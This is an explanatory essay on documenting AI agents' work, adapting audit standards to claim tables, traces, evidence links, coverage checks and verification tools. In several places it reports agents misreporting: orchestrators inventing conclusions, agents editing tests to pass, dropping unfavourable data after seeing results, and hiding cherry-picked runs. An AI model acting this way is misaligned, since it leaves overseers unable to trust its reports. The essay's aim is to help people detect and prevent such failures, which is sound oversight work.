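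The reviewer field in an agent's file should name only a person. If a second model checked the work, the check belongs among the procedures, with that model's version and instructions. The review happens after the agent delivers the report, so the field can default to "Not yet reviewed" until the reviewer replaces it with their name, the date and a note of what they read.

### What one description can cover for many jobs

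An agent that does similar work every day doesn't need a new description each time if each file refers to a central one, as AS 1215 requires for staff records. The FRC's June 2025 guidance similarly lets a firm keep a central account of what an AI tool does, when its use is appropriate, how the firm tested it, what training staff receive, and when the firm approved and retired each version. As a guiding principle, a firm can keep more of the documentation centrally for widely used tools, but the FRC expects more on the audit file when a tool or its use is unusual.

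The online shop could apply this with a single dated page about its agent, listing the product, its normal permissions, the checks the shop ran before adopting it, and its known weaknesses. A report on a job would cite that page and record only what differed on that job. The shop would have to keep old versions of the page, or last year's reports would refer to permissions the agent did not have at the time.

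The FRC lets auditors omit from the file any chatbot that only explains a firm's methods, and some of the tools an agent uses can be omitted too. In the charity's review of school breakfast studies, the file needs to name the search tool, because it determined which studies the agent saw, but not the program that formatted the bibliography. Listing incidental software would make the entry for the search tool harder to find.

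### Work that sub-agents did

An agent with a large job often starts other agents, called sub-agents, gives each one a task, and combines the results. A sub-agent typically sends back a short message, so the lead agent may never see most of the work that its report describes.

When a company has subsidiaries in several countries, the office that signs the audit report relies on work by other offices and sometimes other firms. Paragraph .18 of AS 1215 makes the signing office responsible for ensuring that the documentation for the whole audit exists and is kept. The other auditors' papers may stay elsewhere if the signing office has access to them, but they must meet the documentation standard in full, including the experienced-auditor test. For agents, this means a sub-agent's records should be clear to an outsider as well as to the lead agent that assigned the task.

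For the most important matters, the signing office needs more than access to the papers. Paragraph .19 lists nine things it must obtain, review and keep before it releases its report. The table applies seven of them to the charity's review, assuming the lead agent assigned each of four sub-agents one research database to search.

| What the signing office must obtain | Counterpart for a lead agent | The school breakfast review |
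|---|---|---|
| A document identifying the significant findings, with the papers it refers to | The sub-agent's own summary, with references to its records | Eleven relevant studies, each with the search that found it |
| Significant risks, the response to each and the results | The likeliest ways for the task to go wrong, and what the sub-agent did about them | Older studies use the term "school feeding", so the sub-agent searched for that too |
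| Information that contradicts the final conclusions | Anything that goes against the lead agent's conclusion | One trial in which attendance fell |
| Findings that affect how the accounts combine | Overlaps between sub-agents' results | Two sub-agents found the same trial under different titles |
| Enough information to reconcile the amounts | Counts that add up to the lead agent's totals | 96, 71, 58 and 87 results make 312, and removing 49 duplicates leaves 263 |
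| A schedule of misstatements with their causes | Errors found, whether or not the sub-agent corrected them | A paper whose summary and data table give different attendance rates |
| Serious weaknesses in the company's controls | Faults in a source or tool that could affect other results | One database displayed only its first hundred matches |

The remaining two items are letters of representation from the company's managers and matters the auditor must raise with the company's audit committee. The first loosely corresponds to anything a sub-agent accepted on someone's word, and the second to anything the person who delegated the job needs to know.

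The list is useful because its items are the ones most likely to disappear in a summary. A sub-agent that found ten favourable studies and one unfavourable one may report that "the evidence is broadly positive", and a lead agent that combines four such messages may drop the word "broadly". The FRC's March 2026 guidance describes a worse possibility, in which the orchestrator (the model that coordinates an agentic system) invents conclusions, attributes them to other components and states them overconfidently. The file should therefore keep each sub-agent's message exactly as it arrived, so that a reviewer can check the lead agent's account against it.

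The analogy between audits and agent reports is weaker when it comes to review. In an audit, the signing office's review makes a second professional accountable for the subsidiary's figures. A lead agent that reads a sub-agent's message may be another copy of the same model, and it can't lose a professional licence. Its reading is worth requiring, but it doesn't replace the named person.

### Identifying what the agent examined

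Paragraph .10 of AS 1215 requires the auditor to identify the items inspected, and the PCAOB gives three ways to do so. An auditor who draws a sample from a set of documents can list each item, for example by check number. An auditor who inspects every item above a certain amount need only describe the rule and the source, such as all checks over $10,000 in the October disbursements journal. For a systematic sample, taken at regular intervals, the auditor need only record the source, the starting point and the interval. In the PCAOB's example, the auditor selects every fortieth invoice from the October to December sales journal, starting with invoice 452.

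That last description is short, but it identifies every item. The invoices are numbers 452, 492, 532 and so on, and the *k*th one is 452 + 40(*k* − 1). If the journal ends at invoice 6,451, there are 150 of them and the last is number 6,412. A reader can list all 150, pull invoice 1,052 and check whether it contains what the auditor reported. The auditor also can't skip an awkward invoice unnoticed, because anyone can work out which ones the rule selects.

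Agents inspect a wider range of things than auditors do, but the same methods work. For a file, the record needs the name, location and version, since someone may change the file after the agent reads it. For a command, it needs the command, the folder it ran in, the program version and the result. For a search, it needs the exact query, the database, the date and any filters. Paragraph .10 also requires the auditor to keep copies or extracts of significant contracts. This is a good rule for web pages too, since they may change. An agent that relied on a web page should save the passage and record when it read it.

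A model that picks "a few representative files" has chosen them by judgment, perhaps favouring those with the clearest names, and has not drawn a random sample. Nobody can reconstruct that choice from a rule, so the audit file has to list each item, as with the check numbers. If the agent used a program to draw a random sample, recording the program and its seed (the starting number that fixes the sequence) lets someone else produce the same list. The population must also stay the same, because a seed that selected invoice 1,052 last week may select a different one after new invoices arrive.

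### Making "all" checkable

Agents often report that they examined every item in a set. For a reader to verify that claim, the report must identify the full set and the source of its list of items, and give the number of items, the number examined and the reason for any difference. The PCAOB's example of checks over $10,000 from the October journal works because the journal exists independently of the audit, so a reader can open it and count the checks.

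An agent's list of what it examined often comes from its own search. Suppose the shop's agent searches the program for the word "tax", finds 14 files, reads them and reports that it reviewed all the tax code. Another file calculates the charge under the name "vat", so the search misses it. The agent examined everything on its list, but the list was incomplete. Reporting that it reviewed "all 14 files containing the word 'tax'" would claim less, but a programmer who reads that may well think of "vat".

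| Vague claim | Checkable statement |
|---|---|
| Read all the configuration files | Listed the 41 files in the settings folder and opened 39; the other two were encrypted |
| Checked a sample of invoices | Compared 150 of the 6,000 invoices from number 452 to 6,451, taking every fortieth; 148 matched, and numbers 1,292 and 3,012 did not |
| All tests pass | Ran the full set of 412 tests at 11:40, after the last edit at 11:31: 388 passed, none failed and 24 were skipped |
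| Searched the literature | Ran two queries in four databases on 17 November: 263 different results, of which the agent read 40 summaries and 11 full papers |

The third row matters because test programs commonly skip tests that cannot run on a particular machine. A run with no failures can look like complete success even though 24 tests never ran, and in the shop's case those might be the ones that connect to the tax service. Software that lets an agent read a file may also return only the first part of a long one, so "read the contract" may mean pages 1 to 20 of 64. The report should give the range whenever the agent read only part of a file.

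The set can also change during the work. In an example from the FRC's June 2025 guidance, a retailer's auditors use an AI tool to find accounting entries that might be fraudulent. The tool flags some because their values are unusual for entries with that description posted at that time. The auditors find that the values are right, and realise that the unflagged entries with the same description may be the unusual ones. They examine those too and find wrong descriptions attached to genuine transactions. The team documents why it concluded that none of the entries was fraudulent and why it believes the problem did not extend to other entries. An agent that widens its search partway through should likewise record both the first selection and the second, and why it stopped there.

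### What a trace adds and what it lacks

A trace already contains many of these details, and in some ways it is better than anything an auditor could write. The software writes it during the work, so the agent cannot revise it after learning how the job turned out. The trace shows the order of events, such as whether the tests ran before or after the last edit, and it captures steps that the report leaves out. A complete trace can also support a negative finding, such as that the agent never restarted the server.

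A trace alone doesn't pass the experienced-auditor test. Paragraph .04 of AS 1215 requires audit documentation to be detailed enough to make its purpose, source and conclusions clear, and organised to link clearly to the significant findings. A command in a log has a source and an output, but often no stated purpose. The model's written reasoning before it acts may suggest one, but it is uncertain evidence of why the model acted. The log also doesn't separate the one comparison that supports the conclusion from hundreds of routine steps.

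Some facts never enter the trace. Tom Reid reviews the work after the agent has stopped, and Priya Shah may have agreed to the rounding rule in a meeting. A sub-agent may have a separate log. The software may have cut off long outputs or recorded a web address without the page's contents. If a trace contains passwords or customers' details, the shop may have to remove those entries before an outsider can see it, leaving it incomplete.

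The FRC's March 2026 guidance recommends requiring an agentic system to keep a record of its current state, its goal and its key intermediate outputs, which is something between a trace and a report. The record is meant to keep the system's components on task, but a reviewer could also use it to compare the goal recorded at each stage with the wording of the original request.

### Whether a searchable trace is enough

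The argument against requiring a written account from an agent is that its work already leaves a detailed record. An auditor who inspects an invoice has to write something down, or nobody can tell that the inspection happened. An agent's work is recorded without any extra effort, and AS 1215 accepts electronic files as documentation. Anyone can search that record, or have a language model search it, to answer questions that the writer of a report would never have anticipated. The report is a second account that may not match the record, as shown by the unfaithful claims that Yang and colleagues found. On this argument, the work report is the least reliable document in the file, and demanding a fuller one gives the agent more opportunities to be wrong.

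An agent should not retype what the trace already contains, and where the report and a complete trace differ about what happened, a reader should believe the trace. But even a complete trace may not contain everything a reader needs.

Suppose the trace of the shop's tax change has 2,600 entries, including three comparisons with past invoices. The first covered 500 invoices and used last year's tax rate by mistake, and the second crashed halfway. The third covered all 18,240 invoices and found 37 that differed by a cent. All 37 were for orders that customers had partly returned, and the agent decided that they fell outside the job. A patient reviewer could find the three comparisons and work out that the third counts. The decision to ignore the 37 invoices is much harder to find because no command records it, and the next entry may be an edit to an unrelated comment.

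Searching also depends on knowing what to look for, and the reviewer in this example has never heard of the older program that handles refunds.

A model that reads and explains the whole trace overcomes some of this, since a good model might notice the 37 invoices unprompted. But its explanation is also a written record, produced late and differently for each reader who asks, and nobody has reviewed or signed it. If a model can write a good account on demand, it can write one when the job ends, while the invoice database is still in the same state and a person can check the account against it. The objection is still a good reason to take the facts from something other than the agent's own account. A simple program can copy the model version, times, commands and counts from the trace into the report, which would remove many chances for error.

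The agent would then write only what the log lacks. For the tax change, this includes the purpose of the third comparison, the source of the 18,240 invoices, and the decision about the 37 exceptions, each with the number of the trace entry where a reader can check the facts. For a small job like the spelling corrections, the trace might have a dozen entries that anyone could read in two minutes, so the agent would have almost nothing to add.

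## Linking each conclusion to its evidence

A reader who doubts a sentence in an agent's report should not have to search a trace of 2,600 entries for the record that supports it. Auditors face the same difficulty in files of several thousand working papers, so AS 1215 requires a summary that lists the significant findings and refers to the papers that support them.

### The auditors' list of findings

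Other paragraphs of the PCAOB standard cover the link between evidence and conclusions, which the experienced-auditor test leaves out. Under paragraph .05, the papers should support the basis for the auditor's conclusions on every relevant assertion. Under paragraph .04, auditors should organise them "to provide a clear link to the significant findings or issues". Under paragraph .13, the auditor makes this link in an engagement completion document, which must identify all significant findings or issues and, for each one, either include the information a reader needs or refer to the papers that contain it.

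Suppose the auditors of a clothing company find that it overvalued its unsold winter coats by $60,000. Their entry for this error gives the amount, records that the managers corrected it, and refers to papers F4 (the stock count), F7 (the coats' recent selling prices) and F9 (the correction). A reviewer who doubts the amount can open F7 and ignore the rest of the file.

Paragraph .12 defines significant findings broadly. They include errors in the accounts, disagreements within the team over final conclusions, results that forced a major change in the planned procedures, and circumstances that made a procedure very difficult to apply. By that definition, if a database shows the charity's agent only its first hundred matches, that limit belongs on the list of findings along with the studies.

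A cross-reference does not prove that a conclusion is right, however. Paper F7 may be missing from the file, or it may contain prices for last year's coats. It may also support the figure while another paper, or one that nobody collected, points to a larger error. A link in an agent's report can fail in the same ways, and a check that catches one kind of failure usually misses the others.

### A claim table for an agent's report

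An agent can build its own version of the completion document as a table with one claim in each row. It first splits the report into separate claims, because a sentence such as "I fixed the rounding and the totals match past invoices" makes two claims, and evidence for one does not support the other. It then gives each claim a pointer that a stranger could follow, such as a trace entry, a named version of a file or a saved passage from a web page. If the agent ran the tests six times, "See the test results" is too vague because it doesn't identify the run.

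The table should also show what kind of support the evidence gives, because that determines how a reader checks it. In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to attach a record to every sentence of its answers. Each record names the tool call, the relevant piece of its output and how the sentence relates to that evidence: quotation reuses it directly, compression condenses it, and inference derives something new from it. A reader can check a quotation in seconds. To check a compression, they must read the whole passage, because the agent may have left out something important. To check an inference, they must also follow the reasoning.

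Some claims will have weak support or none. The instructions for one checker in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark of AI research reports, include a good set of labels for claims: supported, partial, contradicted, insufficient material and not cited. A claim is partial if its source supports only one component of it. A claim does not count as contradicted just because its source could not be obtained. The PCAOB drew the same distinction between missing documentation and work that was not done.

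Here is part of such a table for the shop's sales tax change.

| Claim | Evidence | Kind of support | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya Shah approved rounding each item | Question and answer as recorded at 10:25 | Quotation | Supported |
| Of 412 tests, 388 passed, none failed and 24 were skipped | Test output, trace entry 2,391 | Quotation | Supported |
| The new totals match 18,240 past invoices, apart from 37 for partly returned orders | Output of the third comparison, entry 2,204, and the list of 37 | Compression | Supported |
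| The shop's tax now follows the rule | Saved text of the rule; third comparison | Inference | Partial: the older refund program still rounds the total |
| The change will not slow the checkout | None | None | Not tested |

If the agent edited a comment in the code after the third comparison, the third row also needs a pointer to a record of that edit. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the program the agent compared is the one it delivered.

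An agent is more likely to omit the last row, or word it as a fact, than any other row. The report should either include that row with its status or leave it out.

The agent should fill in the table as it works, because links get lost when text passes from one stage to the next. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces citation errors through systems of several research agents. In one example, a researcher agent's note cited Berkshire's 1992 shareholder letter, but the coordinating agent dropped the citation when it paraphrased the note. In another, the final report credited a statement to a different document from the one in the researcher's notes.

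Single agents also lose the links between conclusions and evidence. *APTInvestBench* (2026) had eleven models investigate cyberattacks with fuller or thinner sets of security logs. With thinner logs, the models' reports lost the citations that substantiated some of the attackers' actions. In 27.3% of those losses, the models' searches had returned complete evidence, but the final citations left it out.

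Yu and colleagues had their model write each sentence and its record together for a similar reason. During training, a checker gave each record three marks of 0 or 1, for whether the cited tool call existed, whether the cited evidence was authentic, and whether it supported the sentence in the way stated. The checker multiplied all the marks in an answer, so one invented record among ten good ones reduced the reward for the whole answer to zero. The model's traceability score rose from 77.5% before this stage of training to 93.6% after it. The model was small and answered questions about images, so the result shows that training can teach a model to link sentences to evidence, but not how consistently larger agents would do so over a four-hour job.

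### Whether the source exists

The easiest check is whether the pointer leads to anything. A simple program can confirm that the trace has an entry 2,391, the named version of the file is in storage and a web address opens. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citations to sources that do not exist from citations to real sources that do not support the text, and puts fabricated web addresses at 3–13% of the total. Checking only whether sources support the claims can therefore make a system look more reliable than it is. Because web pages move, a dead address is weaker evidence of fabrication than a missing trace entry. This is another reason for the agent to save the passage it relied on.

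Lin, El and colleagues (2026), in *Data Journalist Agent*, built a system that makes this kind of link for nearly everything it publishes. It turns a dataset into an illustrated web article through seven agents with separate roles:

- The Detective searches the web for background and keeps the address of each item.
- The Analyst writes and runs code, and every finding carries a pointer to the script that produced it.
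- The Editor chooses the findings and drafts paragraphs, noting which findings each one draws on.
- The Designer makes the charts and other media, and the system stores the instructions it used.
- The Programmer assembles the page without adding facts, and the Auditor looks for broken or overlapping elements.
- The Inspector splits the finished page into fragments, such as a sentence or a chart, and binds each to the earlier items behind it.

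A reader can then select a number to reach the line of code that computed it, or a piece of background to reach the address it came from. The Inspector can provide these links without guessing afterwards where a number came from, because the pointers have existed since the Detective and the Analyst did their work.

Lin and colleagues compared 18 of the system's articles with published human articles on the same data, from *The Economist*, *The Pudding* and the TidyTuesday project. A model from another developer tried to trace every claim by rerunning code or fetching the cited source. It succeeded for 93% of the claims in the agent's articles and 25% of those in the human ones. The comparison is uneven because the verifier had the agent's full working record, but only the data and text, without complete code, for the human articles. Lin and colleagues also stress that the figures measure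 whether a claim has a trail that someone can check, not whether it is true. If the Analyst had divided by the wrong total, the claim would still link to its script.

Of 53 people who judged the articles, 66% found the Inspector helpful, but 25% found it distracting, mainly because the trails were dense and one claim could lead to several scripts and sources. The auditors' device avoids some of this by listing only significant findings. An agent can likewise keep a pointer in the file for every claim but show only the important ones beside the short answer.

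### Whether the source supports the claim as stated

An agent can copy a number correctly from a real source and still make a claim the source doesn't support. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) asked agents how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which it had copied correctly from an official filing. But those shares belonged to one firm in the group, and the whole group held 2,854,645.

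A check that looks for the number in the source would accept that answer. Zhu and colleagues therefore gave each figure three verdicts. The value check compares the digits, and any arithmetic, with the source. The binding check tests whether the number is matched to the right entity, concept, period, unit and scope. The support check requires an authoritative source that backs the number and its description together. The answer of 256 passes the value check but fails the other two.

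Of the claims by three current agents that failed at least one check, 68–82% had correct figures or arithmetic attached to the wrong thing. Group totals were the hardest to get right, perhaps because the rules on which firms count towards a group are not printed beside the numbers. An expert estimated that the automatic scorer's false-failure rate on binding (whether a figure is attached to the right thing) was about 20%, but found the same pattern in 131 of 152 failing claims.

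Claims in words can also go beyond their evidence. *DeepFact* (2026) lists the "over-scope leap", a generalisation beyond the evidence's domain, task or population, among the errors in research reports. If the charity's agent cites a trial in rural primary schools for the claim that "free breakfasts improve attendance", the citation is real and relevant, but the claim also covers secondary and urban schools, which the trial didn't study. A row in the claim table should therefore state the population, period and unit, as the invoice row does, so that a reader can compare them with the source.

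An agent's use of a source also doesn't show that the source supports the claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents' evidence, distinguishes what influenced an output from what supports it. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. A program that fills in pointers automatically by listing whatever the agent read before it wrote a sentence records only influence. The survey calls such links "candidate" links until something establishes that the evidence supports the claim, and a claim table could use the same label.

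Sauron, the system that Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, shows how to link a conclusion to its evidence. Sauron judges whether another agent did its job, using a list of criteria for the task. In one example, a user asks an agent to track their February spending and update a report on their house fund, and the agent replies that it has done so. A model called the investigator searches the trace and the final files. Before relying on anything it finds, it must submit a claim, an evidence type and a locator, meaning the exact place where the evidence sits. Each of the twelve evidence types accepts only certain locators. The table gives five of the allowed combinations.

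| What the claim concerns | Locator it must carry | How Sauron checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent used a named tool | The event in the trace | A program inspects the cited event |
| The agent never used a named tool | The tool's name | A program goes through every recorded tool call |
| One event came before another | Exactly two different events | A program compares their positions |
| A stored value | The path to that value | A program compares it with the value in the claim |
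| A conflict between the agent's account and the files | A reference to each side | A separate model reads the claim and both passages |

Sauron then fetches the cited material itself. A program checks exact claims, such as that the savings goal is $20,000, against that material. For claims that need interpretation, a separate model call receives only the claim and the cited passage, not the investigator's earlier reasoning. It checks whether the passage fully supports the claim without added facts or generalisations. In the house-fund example, Sauron finds that the saved report gives $1,147 for Amazon purchases, while the account data in the trace gives $1,832.48.

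Sauron rejects a claim if the locator has the wrong form, the source can't be found or the source doesn't support the wording. It returns the claim to the investigator with a reason and keeps the rejected version on file. A corrected claim gets a new identifier. In the shop's case, Tom Reid could see that the agent first submitted a claim that every invoice matched and then changed it to all but 37.

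The researchers tested Sauron on 2,586 human-judged criteria from 100 personal-assistant tasks. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of reported failures that were real with the share of real failures it caught. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron scored 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the best competitor, and cost 23% less.

A second test used 637 pairs of task records. One record in each pair had a planted fault, such as a claim about something the agent never did, and the other did not. Sauron flagged 97% of the faulty records and 2% of the clean ones. A judge that read only the request and the agent's final answer flagged 51% of the faulty records and 68% of the clean ones, which is worse than guessing. With the full trace, the same judge flagged 84% of the faulty records and 13% of the clean ones, much better than before but still well behind Sauron.

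In experiments that switched off parts of the system, Sauron's F1 fell by 0.15 without access to the trace. Without any checking of claims against their sources, it fell by only 0.03, and the cost fell by 40%. Pointers into the trace are therefore probably worth more in an agent's report than a second model that checks them, at least when the reader is as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks all came from one agent in one field, though. The checking model can also be wrong or be misled by text that an agent wrote to persuade it.

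### Whether anything relevant was left out

An omission is harder to notice, because every link in the report may be sound. The file can lack a detail that a claim needs, or a whole item, such as an experiment that went badly. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, call having the needed details sufficiency and having all the items coverage, and they built a system that checks both for experiments with AI agents.

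They define a record as sufficient for a claim if any two possible runs that leave the same record also agree on whether the claim is true. Formally, if φ(τ) is the record that a run τ leaves and c(τ) is whether the claim is true of that run, then φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂) must imply c(τ₁) = c(τ₂) for every two possible runs.

A record that contains only "388 passed, none failed" is insufficient until the file also gives the times of the test run and the last edit. Without those times, a reader can't tell whether the tests ran after the last edit or before an edit that broke the program.

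ClaimReceipt works this out in advance for a set of simulated hotel-room sales between AI buyers and sellers. Suppose a buyer values a room at $200, has an alternative worth $20 and pays $150, and the room costs the seller $100. The buyer gains 200 − 150 − 20 = $30, the seller gains 150 − 100 = $50, and the sale creates $80 of value. The transcript of their conversation contains the price but may omit the buyer's private valuation, and nobody can recompute the $80 without it.

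Zhu and Chang drew up a grid of 13 groups of fields, such as the private profile, the catalogue of costs and the sequence of offers, against 12 kinds of claim. The grid acts as a contract that specifies which records each claim needs. For each part of the contract, the verifier returns Pass, Invalid or Inconclusive, and it may not accept a reported figure if a required record is missing. Under this grid, a transcript with the reported outcome was not enough to determine any of the 12 claims. The full record was enough to determine all of them, which was expected because the researchers designed it around those claims.

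Zhu and Chang first ran the verifier on 1,392 records from earlier experiments. For 600 scripted sales, it recomputed the results exactly from beginning to end. For the other 792, it started from the AI models' recorded output, because a model may not produce the same text twice. It also matched all five verdicts from an earlier manual audit, including an Invalid verdict for an experiment that used different offer formats in its two groups. Five verdicts are few, and Zhu and Chang note that a crude rule could have matched them too.

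The researchers could not use old records to test coverage, because they had written the list of expected runs after the runs took place. So they planned 30 new sales, with 15 buyer profiles under two conditions, and signed and timestamped the full list before the first sale started. After running the sales, they withheld the last receipt, the signed record of how a sale ended. The remaining 29 receipts formed an unbroken chain, each linked to the one before, and nothing in them looked wrong. But the list had 30 entries, so the verifier returned Inconclusive for coverage and for the accounting that depended on it. In another trial, they withheld the buyers' private information instead. Coverage passed, but all eight claims about individual sales became inconclusive, as the researchers had predicted in writing.

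For the shop, a contract for "the tests pass" would require the command, the version of the program, the time and the number of tests skipped. A contract for "the totals match" would require the output of the comparison, the source of the invoices and the list of exceptions. A small program could mark the claim inconclusive if any of these were missing, regardless of what the agent had written. The rules also have to be clear to outsiders, and Zhu and Chang's may not be. In an informal trial, which they added after their planned one failed, they had a model predict the correct results for eleven planted faults from the written specification. It got three right.

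Measuring coverage requires a list of the required records, written before the work starts. In *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) expresses coverage as C = M/N, where N is the number of records the rules required and M is the number of those found and validated. The charity's agent planned two queries in each of four databases, so N is 8. If one query crashed and left no record, C is 7/8, or 87.5%. If the agent took N from its own log, it would expect seven searches, find seven, and report 100%. Brömme therefore insists that N must not come only from the records under examination.

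Sauron has a related safeguard for words such as "all" and "none". When it judges eight or more criteria together, a separate model checks whether the cited evidence covers the whole set, a subset or an unclear portion. Any result other than the whole set sends the verdict back. Sauron also doesn't treat a search with no matches as proof that something is absent. The shop's agent would have failed that rule because it relied on a search for "tax" to conclude that there was no other tax code.

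Even a complete list of searches doesn't show that an agent read a fair sample of the results. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores each study in a fixed pool from −1 to 1 for the direction and strength of its evidence, and treats the average as the conclusion the pool supports. If six of ten studies score +0.5 and four score −0.5, the average is 0.1, which is close to neutral. An agent that reads only four of the favourable studies gets an average of 0.5, and it can cite all four accurately.

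To measure the effect of listing order, Xiao and colleagues had two open models search 3,169 medical studies on 200 review questions, with either the supporting or the opposing studies listed first. The order alone changed the average score of the studies the models opened by 0.24. A statistical correction reduced this difference to 0.15. The correction predicts a score for every study in the pool, then adjusts the predictions using the studies the agent opened, giving more weight to those it was unlikely to choose. This requires a log of the probability of each choice, which an ordinary agent doesn't keep.

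Their method for studies that the agent could not reach is easier to adopt. If the agent could not reach a fraction ρ of the pool and the rest averages *m*, the true average must lie between (1 − ρ)*m* − ρ and (1 − ρ)*m* + ρ. Suppose the database that displayed only its first hundred matches hid a fifth of the charity's pool, and the studies the agent reached averaged 0.3. The true average would then lie between 0.04 and 0.44. The evidence would still suggest that breakfasts help, but possibly by almost nothing, and the charity's director ought to know that.

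### What each mechanism assumes

The tools for protecting records all depend on something outside the record. Brömme's model makes this explicit by describing each piece of evidence in six parts: the event, the property someone wants to establish, the mechanism, its assumptions, its limitation and the threat it guards against. For Priya Shah's approval, the event is her answer at 10:25 and the property is that an approval took place. The mechanism might be a signed, timestamped entry, which assumes that nobody else could use her account and guards against someone later denying or altering the approval. Its limitation is that it can't show whether she knew that refunds would still round the total.

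The table adapts eight of Brömme's mechanisms to agent work. He offers the model as a vocabulary and has not tested it on a working system.

| Mechanism | What it supports | What it assumes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash, a short code computed from a file's contents | The file has not changed since someone recorded the hash | The file still exists and the method of computing is consistent | Whether the contents are true or complete |
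| Outside timestamp | The hash existed by a certain time | The timestamping service is independent and available | When the event itself happened |
| Signature | A particular key signed the record | Only the named person or agent could use the key | Whether the signer was honest |
| Recorded approval | Someone approved or rejected a step | Identity, authority and the rules in force can be checked separately | Whether the decision was sound |
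| Numbered entries | The order the records declare | Somebody controls the numbering and can detect gaps | Whether one event caused another |
| Logging software | An event passed through the log | Nothing can bypass the log unnoticed | Events outside the log |
| Comparison with a list of expected events | The required records are present | Someone defined the list independently of the agent's account | Events nobody thought to expect |
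| Review by an auditing agent | A model compared selected records with the rules | The rules are current and the model reads them correctly | Whether the work truly complies |

The first three mechanisms mostly help with existence, because they let a reader trust that the cited record is the original. Only the list of expected events directly addresses omissions. The mechanisms are weakest on support. Cryptography cannot show that a trial in rural primary schools justifies a claim about all schools, so a person or a model has to read the source.

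Brömme leaves open who checks the auditing agent, which could produce a signed and timestamped finding that misrepresents the evidence. He recommends giving it its own keys and its own route to the records, and having people regularly compare a sample of its findings with the evidence. He suggests that small teams can approximate the separation with independent maintainers or read-only observers. The online shop could adopt a modest version by storing traces where the agent can't edit them and having Tom Reid open the evidence behind a few rows he picks himself.

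## Recording judgments, contrary findings and later changes

A claim table starts from the claims the agent chose to make, so it may have no row for evidence against them. Auditors have the same problem with any file they organise around their conclusions. Paragraph .08 of AS 1215 therefore requires them to keep evidence that contradicts those conclusions.

### Evidence against the conclusion

Under paragraph .08, the file must include any information the auditor identified about a significant finding that contradicts or is inconsistent with the final conclusion. It must also show what the auditor did in response and how the team resolved differences of professional judgment. Suppose the clothing company's auditors accept its value for the winter coats, although a warehouse supervisor told them that a burst pipe had soaked some boxes. The file must include the supervisor's remark, the inspection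 that found damp in three of fifty boxes, and the auditors' reason for accepting the value anyway.

Under the background notes to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 3 Audit Documentation*, auditors may leave out information that seemed contradictory only because it was wrong or incomplete, if they resolved the conflict by obtaining complete and correct information. For example, if a supervisor's remark seemed contradictory because the supervisor was thinking of another warehouse, and the repair records confirm this, the report can omit the remark.

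An agent could easily stretch this exception by calling any unwelcome result a mistake. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps a company compare two versions of a product on different groups of users. In several sessions, the agent recommended removing readings from unfavourable days. Some users had already found that dropping a date made the result statistically significant, and then asked the agent to look for a valid reason to drop it. The company now audits finished sessions for exclusions that someone added after seeing the results.

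Under a stricter test, the agent may leave out a contrary result only if it can point to a fault that would have disqualified the result even if it had been welcome. The online shop's first comparison with past invoices used last year's tax rate, so the agent may leave it out whatever it showed, but it may not omit a day's sales figures just because they were poor.

Paragraph .08 covers only information that the auditor "has identified", and it is harder to define what an agent has identified. A database search may list a contrary study that the agent never opens, or the agent may open the study and never mention it again. A sensible rule is to count whatever the agent opened. The record of its searches covers the studies it found but did not open.

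### Events that belong in the report

Paragraph .12 requires auditors to document each significant finding, what they did about it and the basis for their conclusion. Most awkward situations in an agent's work closely resemble ones the audit rules cover.

| Event | Closest audit rule | What the report might record |
|---|---|---|
| A result pointed the other way | Contradictory information (.08) | School attendance fell in one trial, and why the agent still concluded that breakfasts help |
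| The agent skipped or changed a test | Serious difficulty in applying a procedure (.12) | 24 tests could not reach the tax service; the agent changed the expected total in one other test |
| An approach failed and the plan changed | Results that require a significant change to planned procedures (.12) | The studies measured attendance differently, so the agent did not combine their figures |
| Two sub-agents disagreed | Disagreement over a final conclusion (.12) | One judged a trial to be randomised and the other did not; the lead agent checked the methods section |
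| The agent departed from its instructions | Justification for departures from the standards (2004 notes) | The shop's coding rules ban new libraries, but the agent added one for exact decimals |

Changed tests need the most care. If an agent edits a test to expect the program's wrong answer, the number of passing tests rises. The report should give the old and new versions of the test and the reason for the change, so that a reviewer can decide whether the test or the program was wrong.

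An auditor who disagrees with the final conclusion should document the disagreement personally. For agents, the nearest equivalent is the dissenting sub-agent's original message, which the file should already contain.

### Which dead ends to keep

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 24,008 agent runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and reported that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the cost. A report that described every failure would be unreadable, but if it left them all out, a later agent may repeat them.

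The agent should report a dead end if knowing about it would change how much a competent reader trusts the conclusion or what that reader would do next. Other dead ends can stay in the trace.

By that rule, the shop's report can omit the comparison that used the wrong tax rate. The second comparison crashed halfway. If the computer ran out of memory, the crash can stay in the trace, but if the new tax code caused it, the report should explain it. The report must include the 37 invoices that differed by a cent, since they limit the claim that the totals match. It should also briefly mention any failed approach that the next programmer would naturally try.

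Repeated attempts are easy to overlook because each failure looks trivial. Suppose an agent tries 20 useless changes to a web page, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work by luck. If the trials are independent, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reader who hears only about the change that appeared to work will trust it too much, so the report must give the number of attempts.

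*Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a case from Owen's InnovationEval study in which research agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they knew about it. After Owen removed the selection that fell outside the rules, little of the claimed improvement remained. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists retries, sample counts and excluded runs among the choices that people can adjust after seeing results. An agent can avoid suspicion of doing this by recording its limits on these choices before it starts.

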